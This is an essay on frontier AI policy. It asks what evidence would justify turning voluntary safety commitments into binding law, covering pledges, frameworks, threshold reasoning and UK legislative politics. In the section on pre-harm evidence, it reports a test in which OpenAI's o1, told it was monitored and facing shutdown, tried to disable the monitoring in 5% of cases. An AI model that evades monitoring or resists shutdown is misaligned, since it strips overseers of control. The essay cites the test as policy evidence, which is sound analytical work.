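# What evidence would justify moving from voluntary AI commitments to binding law

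## Voluntary commitments, binding law and the steps between them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 most governments have dealt with these companies through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Binding law sets duties in a statute or regulation, lets a public body enforce them, and penalizes companies that breach them. Governments have often described voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to binding law without saying what evidence would justify the move.

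### What the companies have promised

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the White House on eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to work towards sharing what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models, research harms such as bias, and support AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

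The commitments were loosely worded. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then released, which excluded GPT-4 and every other model the public was using in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, record that the White House changed the scope that September to models stronger than the signing company's own best. Eight more companies signed that month, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a larger gap. The companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights for anyone to download. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway, arguably without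 breaking its commitments.

The Biden administration presented the voluntary commitments as temporary, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The administration also issued an executive order on AI that was supposed to build on the commitments, but the government later rescinded it. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the commitments themselves.

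At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. They came from a wider set of countries and included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, contains the new terms. Each organisation would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and would publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found, at least on paper. But each company set its own thresholds, and the signatories could change their approach as the science developed if they gave public reasons.

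METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. By then, four more organisations had joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. The newest promise, the Joint Commitment that six companies made to the White House in September 2026, is also voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

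### From pledge to licence

Several arrangements lie between an unenforced promise and full state control, and much of the argument about "regulating AI" is about which of them to adopt. They differ in who decides what counts as safe and in what happens when a company fails to meet that standard.

A *pledge*, such as the 2023 White House commitments, gives the government a list of signatories and some shared vocabulary, but the government cannot enforce it.

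A *published framework* gives outsiders something more specific to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company commits to maintaining named protections, including classifiers that guard against dangerous requests and security controls against theft. The company can still rewrite the document, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The February version dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that an escape clause in a footnote had already made that commitment conditional, though many readers had taken it as firm.

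Under a *testing agreement*, a government body examines the models itself. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. The testing is voluntary, however, and these agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release.

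In *co-regulation*, industry writes or signs a code and the state backs it with legal force. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Under one measure that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance some other way.

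A *disclosure law* requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but lets them decide what the safety standard contains. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets its thresholds. The duty to comply lets the state enforce the company's own published plan, but it also gives the company a reason to put less in the plan. Anthropic already handles the California requirements in a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy.

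Under a *mandatory standard*, the state itself decides what developers must do. Illinois has gone part of the way. Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the state's bill requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that the governor signed it on 6 July. An audit requirement prescribes a practice but does not specify how safe a model must be. A complete standard would do both, for instance by naming a capability and the protection required for any model that has it.

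A *licence* requires a company to get permission before it acts, whereas under the other arrangements it may generally go ahead unless the state finds a breach. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Neither the EU nor any US state licenses frontier models.

Industries often move through these steps in order. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how safety practices that airlines adopted through their trade associations later became the basis of federal rules. Frontier AI has followed this pattern so far, since Williams and Freund trace the California, New York and EU rules back to the companies' own frameworks. Wildeford doubts the pattern will hold, because aviation had decades to work out its standards and AI capabilities move much faster.

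### What law can add, and what it can cost

Voluntary commitments can have legal consequences. Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent look at what comparable companies do, so a widely adopted safety practice can become the standard for judging those that skip it. A reader replying to the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* adds that a company that advertises its safety practices and then abandons them may face claims of deceptive advertising or, if it is publicly traded, of misleading shareholders. Comparing a statute with no constraint at all would therefore exaggerate its benefit, which is only the reduction in harm beyond what promises, reputation and existing liability already achieve.

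The most obvious thing binding law adds is coverage of companies that made no voluntary commitment. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 20 Seoul signatories, so the Seoul commitments do not bind them. A statute covers every developer that falls within its terms, although only as far as the jurisdiction extends.

Law can also compel companies to disclose information. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 53% on the White House commitments, but they could count only what the companies had made public. A company that scored zero might have broken a commitment or kept it without any public record. A regulator with the power to demand documents could find out which. Governments can also withhold information about voluntary arrangements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration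 had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Penalties matter mainly because of competition. Suppose two developers would both be better off if each spent an extra three months on safeguards. If only one waits, the other takes the customers, so each has a reason to skip the delay whatever its rival does. Promises do little to solve this prisoner's dilemma, but a fine can. Let *g* be what a company gains by skipping the safeguards, *p* the chance that the regulator catches it and *F* the fine. Considering money alone, skipping is unprofitable once *p* × *F* exceeds *g*. Even a large fine may therefore achieve little if the regulator cannot see what happens inside the company, because *p* is then close to zero.

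Anthropic now makes this argument about itself. It states in its policy that it "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the best remedy is probably third-party governance of all relevant developers. The argument deserves caution, both because it excuses the company's own retreat from a promise and because Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Still, a company that asks for outside control of its own industry is not simply arguing for its own interest. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

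Some evidence suggests that law influences companies even before anyone enforces it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. It judged that these frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The timing is only suggestive, because the same companies were also releasing more capable models and might have revised their frameworks anyway.

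Binding law also has several drawbacks, of which rigidity is probably the most serious. The White House changed the scope of its voluntary commitments within two months by announcing a new version, and few legislatures could amend a statute that fast. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Full environmental reviews under the act have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have held up the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. The risk is greater where the underlying science is unsettled. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and legislators are unlikely to be able to either.

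Compliance also costs money, and some of that spending achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues observe that the White House asked companies that largely do not develop models to strengthen their protection of model weights. A company can ignore an ill-fitting requirement in a voluntary scheme, but under a statute it must either pay someone to document why the requirement does not apply or meet it anyway.

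That burden tends to favour incumbents. An annual audit or a compliance team has a large fixed cost, which takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue than of Google's. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its framework duty. A less obvious advantage is harder to offset. If legislators model the law on the leading companies' frameworks, later entrants have to follow practices that their established rivals designed.

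### Four kinds of evidence

The case for binding law rests on several claims, each of which needs different evidence. Past harm, and AI capabilities that make harm possible, help show whether there is a danger worth legislating about. Companies' record of keeping their voluntary commitments helps show whether they will deal with the danger without being required to. Evidence about the state's ability to write a workable rule helps show whether law would do any better. People on both sides tend to argue from whichever evidence suits them and treat the other claims as settled.

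*Harm that has occurred* has the most political force. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. But harm alone does not show that a new law is necessary. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 telephone statute. Governments also cannot always wait for this evidence, because the gravest risks people attribute to AI may leave no opportunity to legislate afterwards.

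Evidence of *capability that makes harm possible* arrives earlier and is harder to interpret. Developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models measures what they could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards, which is the right measure if the worry is theft of the weights. It is much less informative about what an ordinary user could get from the product on sale. Even with a capable model, actual damage still requires a person or a malfunction to cause it.

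Evidence of whether companies keep their promises is harder to collect than it looks, because some promises can't be classed simply as kept or broken. A company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, or made one so vague that it could hardly be broken. It may also have withdrawn a promise before it was tested, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Such a withdrawal is poor evidence of bad faith, but fairly good evidence of how much a government can rely on such promises in its own plans.

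*The state's own ability to write a workable rule* gets the least attention. If no one can describe a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, a statute built on such a test will impose costs without reducing harm. The twelve published frameworks give drafters something to copy, as do the US state laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those laws are some evidence that legislatures can write rules about disclosure, but little evidence that they can write a good safety standard. Even a sound rule may achieve little more than a voluntary commitment if the body responsible for it cannot apply it impartially. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,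 had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

### Binding frontier AI rules in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules? | Instrument | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Yes | AI Act, with Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 |
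| China | Yes, for generative AI services offered to the public | Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 |
| California | Yes | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Yes | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yes | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| United States (federal) | No | None | Voluntary commitments |
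| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan | No | None | Voluntary commitments or guidance |

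## How much evidence to require before legislating

Politicians who disagree about regulating AI tend to agree that policy should rest on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this idea through directives from two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation. This agreement settles little without a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before officials act on it. For example, one official may wait until people are injured while another acts on a worrying laboratory test, and both can call their policy evidence-based.

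It is best to set the standard before looking at the evidence, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that the evidence just meets or just misses. Tobacco is the usual warning. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that the companies responded by supporting research organisations that called for more studies. Nobody had said how many studies would be enough, so the companies could always ask for another. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much proof can also lead governments to neglect some risks altogether.

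### Two ways to be wrong

A government can pass a law that does more harm than good because the danger was small or companies would have dealt with it anyway. It can also legislate only after a harm that an earlier law would have prevented. These errors resemble false positives and false negatives in statistics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false finding distorts later research. A regulator who wrongly treats a dangerous substance as safe may do far more damage than one who raises a false alarm. Some philosophers therefore argue that regulators should tolerate more false alarms than scientists do, but legislators can't determine from this argument how many more to accept.

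Legislating needlessly and legislating too late harm different people. A needless law first burdens developers, especially small ones, and then people who would have benefited from products that arrive late or never. Strict drug approval, for example, protects patients from badly tested medicines but delays good ones, and the patients who would have recovered sooner seldom know it. When a law comes too late, the public bears most of the harm, including people who never used the product. Companies may eventually pay too. Bommasani and colleagues put the tobacco industry's payments at $200 billion to $240 billion in the 25 years after its 1998 settlement with US states.

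The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that governments have erred more often by acting late. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reviewed supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that many had involved no regulation at all. Where governments had regulated, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He argues that governments delay because regulation soon imposes costs on influential parties, while the harm from delay is uncertain or distant. That description fits frontier AI fairly well. But Steel's comparison probably undercounts needless regulation, since products that regulation kept off the market leave little historical record.

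### A threshold for legislating

A simple rule shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the chance in any year that frontier AI causes some serious harm while only voluntary commitments are in place. (This is the chance of the harm itself, not of a regulator catching a company.) Let *L* be the loss if the harm happens, so that the expected loss is *p* × *L* a year. A law prevents only a share of that loss, *r*, beyond what voluntary measures already prevent. If the law costs *C* a year, it is worth passing when

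*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the chance of harm that the evidence has to support:

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

*C* includes the cost of compliance, the cost of running a regulator, and the benefits people lose when products are late or never appear. On the other side, *p* and *L* should cover only the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Bommasani and colleagues call this the marginal risk and recommend that policymakers base their reasoning on it.

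Suppose *L* is $500 billion, *C* is $2 billion, and *r* is 0.2, meaning the law would prevent a fifth of the loss. Then *L* × *r* is $100 billion, and the threshold is 2/100, or 2% a year. The table shows how the threshold changes with *r*. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI law.

| Share of the loss the law prevents (*r*) | *L* × *r* | Yearly chance of harm needed to justify the law |
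| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 25 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.8% |

Two legislators might agree that the yearly chance of harm is 5% but disagree about how much a bill would help. The one who thinks it would prevent a fifth of the loss should vote for it, while the one who thinks it would prevent a twentieth should vote against it. Another alarming test result would lead them to vote the same way only if it raised their shared estimate above 8%. The size of the risk alone is never enough to decide whether to legislate, because a law that changes nothing wastes money however dangerous the technology is.

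Under this rule, the harm also need not be likely. If the threshold is 2%, a legislator can be right to act even if they expect no harm in the coming year. If *p* is 5% and *r* is 0.2, each year of delay forgoes a benefit of 5 to avoid a cost of 2. The net loss is 3, minus the value of what legislators learn by waiting (the option value of waiting).

So far the rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) compares a sure loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. Most people would take the sure loss, even though the gamble loses slightly less on average, for the same reason that they buy insurance. A government that shares this attitude can give *L* extra weight. Doubling the weight of *L* in the earlier example lowers the threshold from 2% to 1%.

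### When nobody knows the probability

Often no one can say what *p* is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for an answer. He distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range, from pure uncertainty, where people can describe the outcomes but cannot assign them any probability.

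The threshold is still useful under bounded uncertainty, because a regulator can check whether the whole range falls above or below it. Economists call this breakeven analysis. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the low end. In the AI example with *r* at 0.2, a range for *p* of 3% to 10% would justify the law and a range of 0.1% to 1% would not.

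A range of 0.1% to 5% straddles the threshold, so the law would bring a net loss of 1.9 at the low end and a net gain of 3 at the high end. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes a method for such cases that he calls α-precaution. The decision-maker gives a weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best case, then chooses the option with the better weighted average. Here the decision-maker chooses the law if 3α exceeds 1.9(1 − α), which means α is above about 0.39. The method doesn't determine α, which depends on how a person balances fear of disaster against hope of benefit, but it makes that judgment explicit so that others can challenge it.

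Under pure uncertainty there is no range to work with. One candidate is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends it when three conditions hold: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-maker cares little about the gains given up, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein replies that real disputes rarely meet the condition about gains. He says eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to a ban or a very strict licence, but a much weaker one to a law that imposes little burden and leaves most of the gains in place.

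Irreversible losses raise a different problem. If *L* is human extinction and a government treats it as infinite, any law with the slightest effect passes the test at any cost, however small *p* is. Gardiner tries to prevent this by requiring that threats be realistic. But as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a rough judgment of probability, so legislators still have to estimate *p*, at least roughly.

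When the possible losses are smaller, economists add some value to options that a government can later undo. This can favour legislating as well as waiting, because a legislature can repeal a statute, but no one can recall model weights once people around the world have copied them. Still, early rules can be hard to undo if companies build their products and habits around them.

### Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

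The threshold rule is a small part of cost-benefit analysis. In the full version, analysts estimate each policy's possible results and their likelihoods, put a monetary value on each result (usually by asking what people would pay to gain or avoid it), and favour the policy with the highest expected net benefit. This method counts the benefits a rule would destroy, which is its great strength. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar John McGinnis uses this kind of reasoning to argue that regulating AI for existential risk would hold back extraordinary benefits and should wait until regulators know more.

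Critics object that cost-benefit analysis encourages people to treat poorly understood dangers as if their probabilities were known. The threshold rule can encourage the same mistake, since a result calculated from a guessed *p* is no more reliable than the guess. Critics also object that adding up gains and losses ignores who receives them. This matters for frontier AI because a company can profit from a risk that falls on people who never agreed to it.

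The precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 takes the weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Applied to AI, the strong form would require a developer to show, to some stated standard, that a model was safe.

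Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and it therefore forbids both. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may increase the use of coal. Tighter limits on arsenic in public water may raise the water's price enough that people switch to private wells that contain more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

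Defenders reply that few people hold the version he attacked. The economist Alan Randall points out that most formulations apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Under Steel's version, a precaution is acceptable only if the same principle would not also rule it out, and the government should choose the cheapest precaution that passes. Critics say that a principle this mild is trivial. Steel answers that it still excludes any decision method that stalls whenever probabilities are missing, and that governments have often used uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

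These replies successfully answer the charge that precaution is incoherent. They are less helpful in choosing an AI law, because supporters can point to a catastrophe that regulation might have prevented, and opponents can point to deaths from diseases that a delayed system might have helped to cure. A precautionary legislator still has to compare these losses, which will look a lot like cost-benefit analysis.

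Cost-benefit analysis can also recommend precaution. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that it may do so where AI is closely connected to other systems and one failure can set off others. Climate change is a precedent: Britain's Stern Review estimated that inaction could cost 5% of world output a year, and perhaps up to 20%, against about 1% for cutting emissions. Cost-benefit analysis and the strong precautionary principle will often agree when evidence is plentiful. When evidence is missing, the strong precautionary principle requires the developer to supply it, while cost-benefit analysis as McGinnis uses it leaves that burden on the regulator.

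### What counts as evidence before any harm

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. The resulting *California Report*, a forerunner of SB 53, argues that evidence should include more than harm that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They want policymakers to also use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (red-teaming) and comparisons with historical cases.

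The report's main example of modelling is energy companies' climate research. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. For adversarial testing, the report cites an experiment on OpenAI's 2024 model o1. When testers led the model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. The historical cases include the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, and many of the underlying weaknesses persisted because later systems depended on the original design.

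These four sources inform different parts of the threshold rule. Modelling can help to estimate *p* and *L*. Adversarial testing gives only partial evidence about *p*, since a model that misbehaves in a staged test may never meet the same conditions in use. Only historical cases provide much evidence about *r*, because they show what earlier laws achieved.

The nuclear comparison makes prediction look easier than it is for AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory that let them foresee the explosion. The report calls current techniques for evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc", and says that the worrying behaviour in tests probably did not show an immediate risk. Its choice of historical examples is also open to question. Some commenters on the draft said that AI companies had been more open about safety than tobacco or oil companies, and others wanted examples of policies that failed.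 The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right, so these cases cannot show how often such warnings are false. The evidence still has value, because imperfect tests may be enough to show that the chance of a harm meets a threshold of 1% or 2%.

### Why disclosure needs less proof than a licence

The evidence needed depends on the law as well as the danger, so no single threshold applies to all regulation. As an illustration, a disclosure law might cost 0.1 a year and prevent 5% of the loss, while a licence might cost 10 a year and prevent half. With *L* still at 500, the disclosure law is worth passing once *p* exceeds 0.4%, and the licence once *p* exceeds 4%. A government that already has the disclosure law should count only what the licence would add, which is 45% of the loss for a further 9.9 a year, and this raises the licence's threshold to 4.4%.

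Disclosure will probably be cheap for companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, and that a duty to report incidents costs a company little until it has an incident to report. The government's costs can be larger. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be greater.

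Disclosure also produces evidence for the next decision. Randall argues that governments should demand less proof for a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat. Sunstein suggests a scale in which weak evidence of harm supports research, somewhat stronger evidence supports public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports regulatory controls. Licensing requires evidence near the strongest end of that scale, because a mistaken refusal or a long queue keeps the whole product from users.

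But a disclosure law must also be effective, however little it costs. If companies publish vague documents and leave out awkward incidents, the law might prevent only 0.1% of the loss, which would raise its threshold to 20%, five times that of the licence. Reporting systems in other fields give some cause for concern, since compliance has been poor even where reporting was mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Supporters of disclosure therefore need some evidence that people will check what companies publish and act on it.

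### Findings that would weaken the case for law

Anyone who sets a standard of proof should also be able to say what would count against legislating. The estimate of danger would fall if careful trials showed that people with access to the best models, with safeguards removed, do no better at a dangerous task than people with a search engine. It would also fall if predicted harms repeatedly failed to appear after models passed the capability levels that were supposed to make them likely.

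Other findings would lower *r*. The most important would be independent audits showing that companies keep their voluntary commitments even when doing so delays a profitable release. Other evidence might show that existing liability law already deters the conduct a new law would target, that developers covered by the EU or California rules behave no differently from comparable developers outside them, or that most of the danger comes from companies beyond the legislature's reach. The last finding would weaken the case for a national law but might strengthen the case for an international one.

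Evidence that similar laws had delayed valuable products or driven out small developers would raise *C*. It would weaken the case for licences most and might barely affect the case for disclosure.

A few years without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant 2%, the chance of avoiding one for five years is still about 90%. Quiet years are far more informative about harms that would be frequent, such as fraud using cloned voices, because a real problem would already have produced many cases.

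## What would move the United Kingdom to legislate

Britain is a good test of whether evidence can move a government from voluntary commitments to binding law. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In February 2024 ministers set out their conditions for legislating. Labour won power that July on a promise of binding rules, but in December 2026 Britain still had no frontier AI statute, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

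### The five conditions of 2024

The fullest official statement is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative ministers issued in February 2024. They expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". They also feared that rules made too early would miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. They would therefore legislate only if five conditions held:

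1. Existing mitigations were "no longer adequate".
2. The government had "identified interventions that would mitigate risks in a targeted way".
3. It was "not sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively by all relevant parties".
4. The risks "could not be effectively mitigated using existing legal powers".
5. It was confident that mandatory measures would "significantly mitigate risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

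The third and fifth conditions put the burden of proof in opposite places. Ministers satisfy the third if they lack confidence in voluntary measures, and because it covers "all relevant parties", one important developer's refusal to take part should be enough. To satisfy the fifth, they must be confident about the effects of an untried law. A cautious minister could withhold that confidence indefinitely, since the conditions include no measure of what is adequate or undue and no date for a decision. The government did promise an update on its plans by the end of 2024, but Sunak lost office that July.

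Elsewhere in the document, ministers nearly conceded that two of the conditions had been met. They wrote that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the most powerful systems. They also warned that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms built highly capable models. However, all seven companies the government asked to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit did so.

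Ministers' rough idea was to regulate a small number of developers, which the government would identify by the computing power used to train a model and by the model's results on tests of risky capabilities. They listed as open questions when to intervene and how to enforce the rules.

### The bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The promise was not conditional on evidence, so in principle Labour only had to win the election. Peter Kyle, the new science and technology secretary, planned a narrow bill to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into a legal duty. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, the bill would have required companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing.

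Labour expected to introduce the bill before Christmas 2024, but party sources later said it would not come before summer 2025. City AM reported that ministers wanted to align with Washington's deregulatory position and were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. Kyle then replaced the narrow bill with a comprehensive one that would also cover copyright. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that this would not be ready before the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its legislative programme. That speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill.

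None of these reasons came from new evidence about AI. Investment is a legitimate concern, and the fifth condition allows for it. But the leading companies had already agreed to testing, so a legal duty to test should have added little burden unless they wanted to remain free to refuse. If they did, the government had less reason to rely on the agreements. Adding copyright probably also made a bill harder to pass, because it brought in a separate dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

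The copyright dispute also affected how much Britain would be harmed by losing access to foreign AI models. Out-Law's *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) described a shift in March 2026 away from training models in Britain and towards adopting models trained elsewhere. Ministers will take any threat of losing foreign models more seriously when their country relies on them more.

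### Ministers and Parliament in autumn 2026

Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes it partly to an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies abroad. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little while it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

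*U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted countries to strengthen and build defences against AI risks. At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI that could surpass human control) because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there.

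John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is very different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain but abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened there.

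Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves ministers to decide what is necessary. His examples are more informative. He cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s, as proof that the government acts when "new harms emerge". In both cases ministers could point to people in Britain whom the technology had already hurt.

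He also praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, because earlier factory laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. This is a better argument for giving AISI legal powers than for doing without a law. Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills, whereas AISI can examine a company's models only if the company agrees.

On 18 November a cross-party committee of MPs made a detailed case for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework. Five concern information. AISI has no statutory right to examine models, developers have no duty to prove their models safe before release, submit to independent verification or report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three concern control. The government cannot halt a dangerous deployment,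 and there are too few safeguards on companies' internal use of models and on irreversible releases. The committee also wanted a definition of acceptable risk and better ways for injured people to get redress.

The committee's evidence about the voluntary system is more useful than a list of missing powers, which shows what a law could add but not how much harm it would prevent. The committee pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about safety. The last of these is the hardest for supporters of the voluntary approach to answer, because a government most needs its own powers when there is a disagreement. The committee did not think regulation would be enough by itself, and suggested combining targeted rules with a duty on developers to prevent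 harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read two passages to MPs the next day. The committee's chair published a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI reported that companies were using AI to build their next models. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Neither passage contains a recommendation on legislation.

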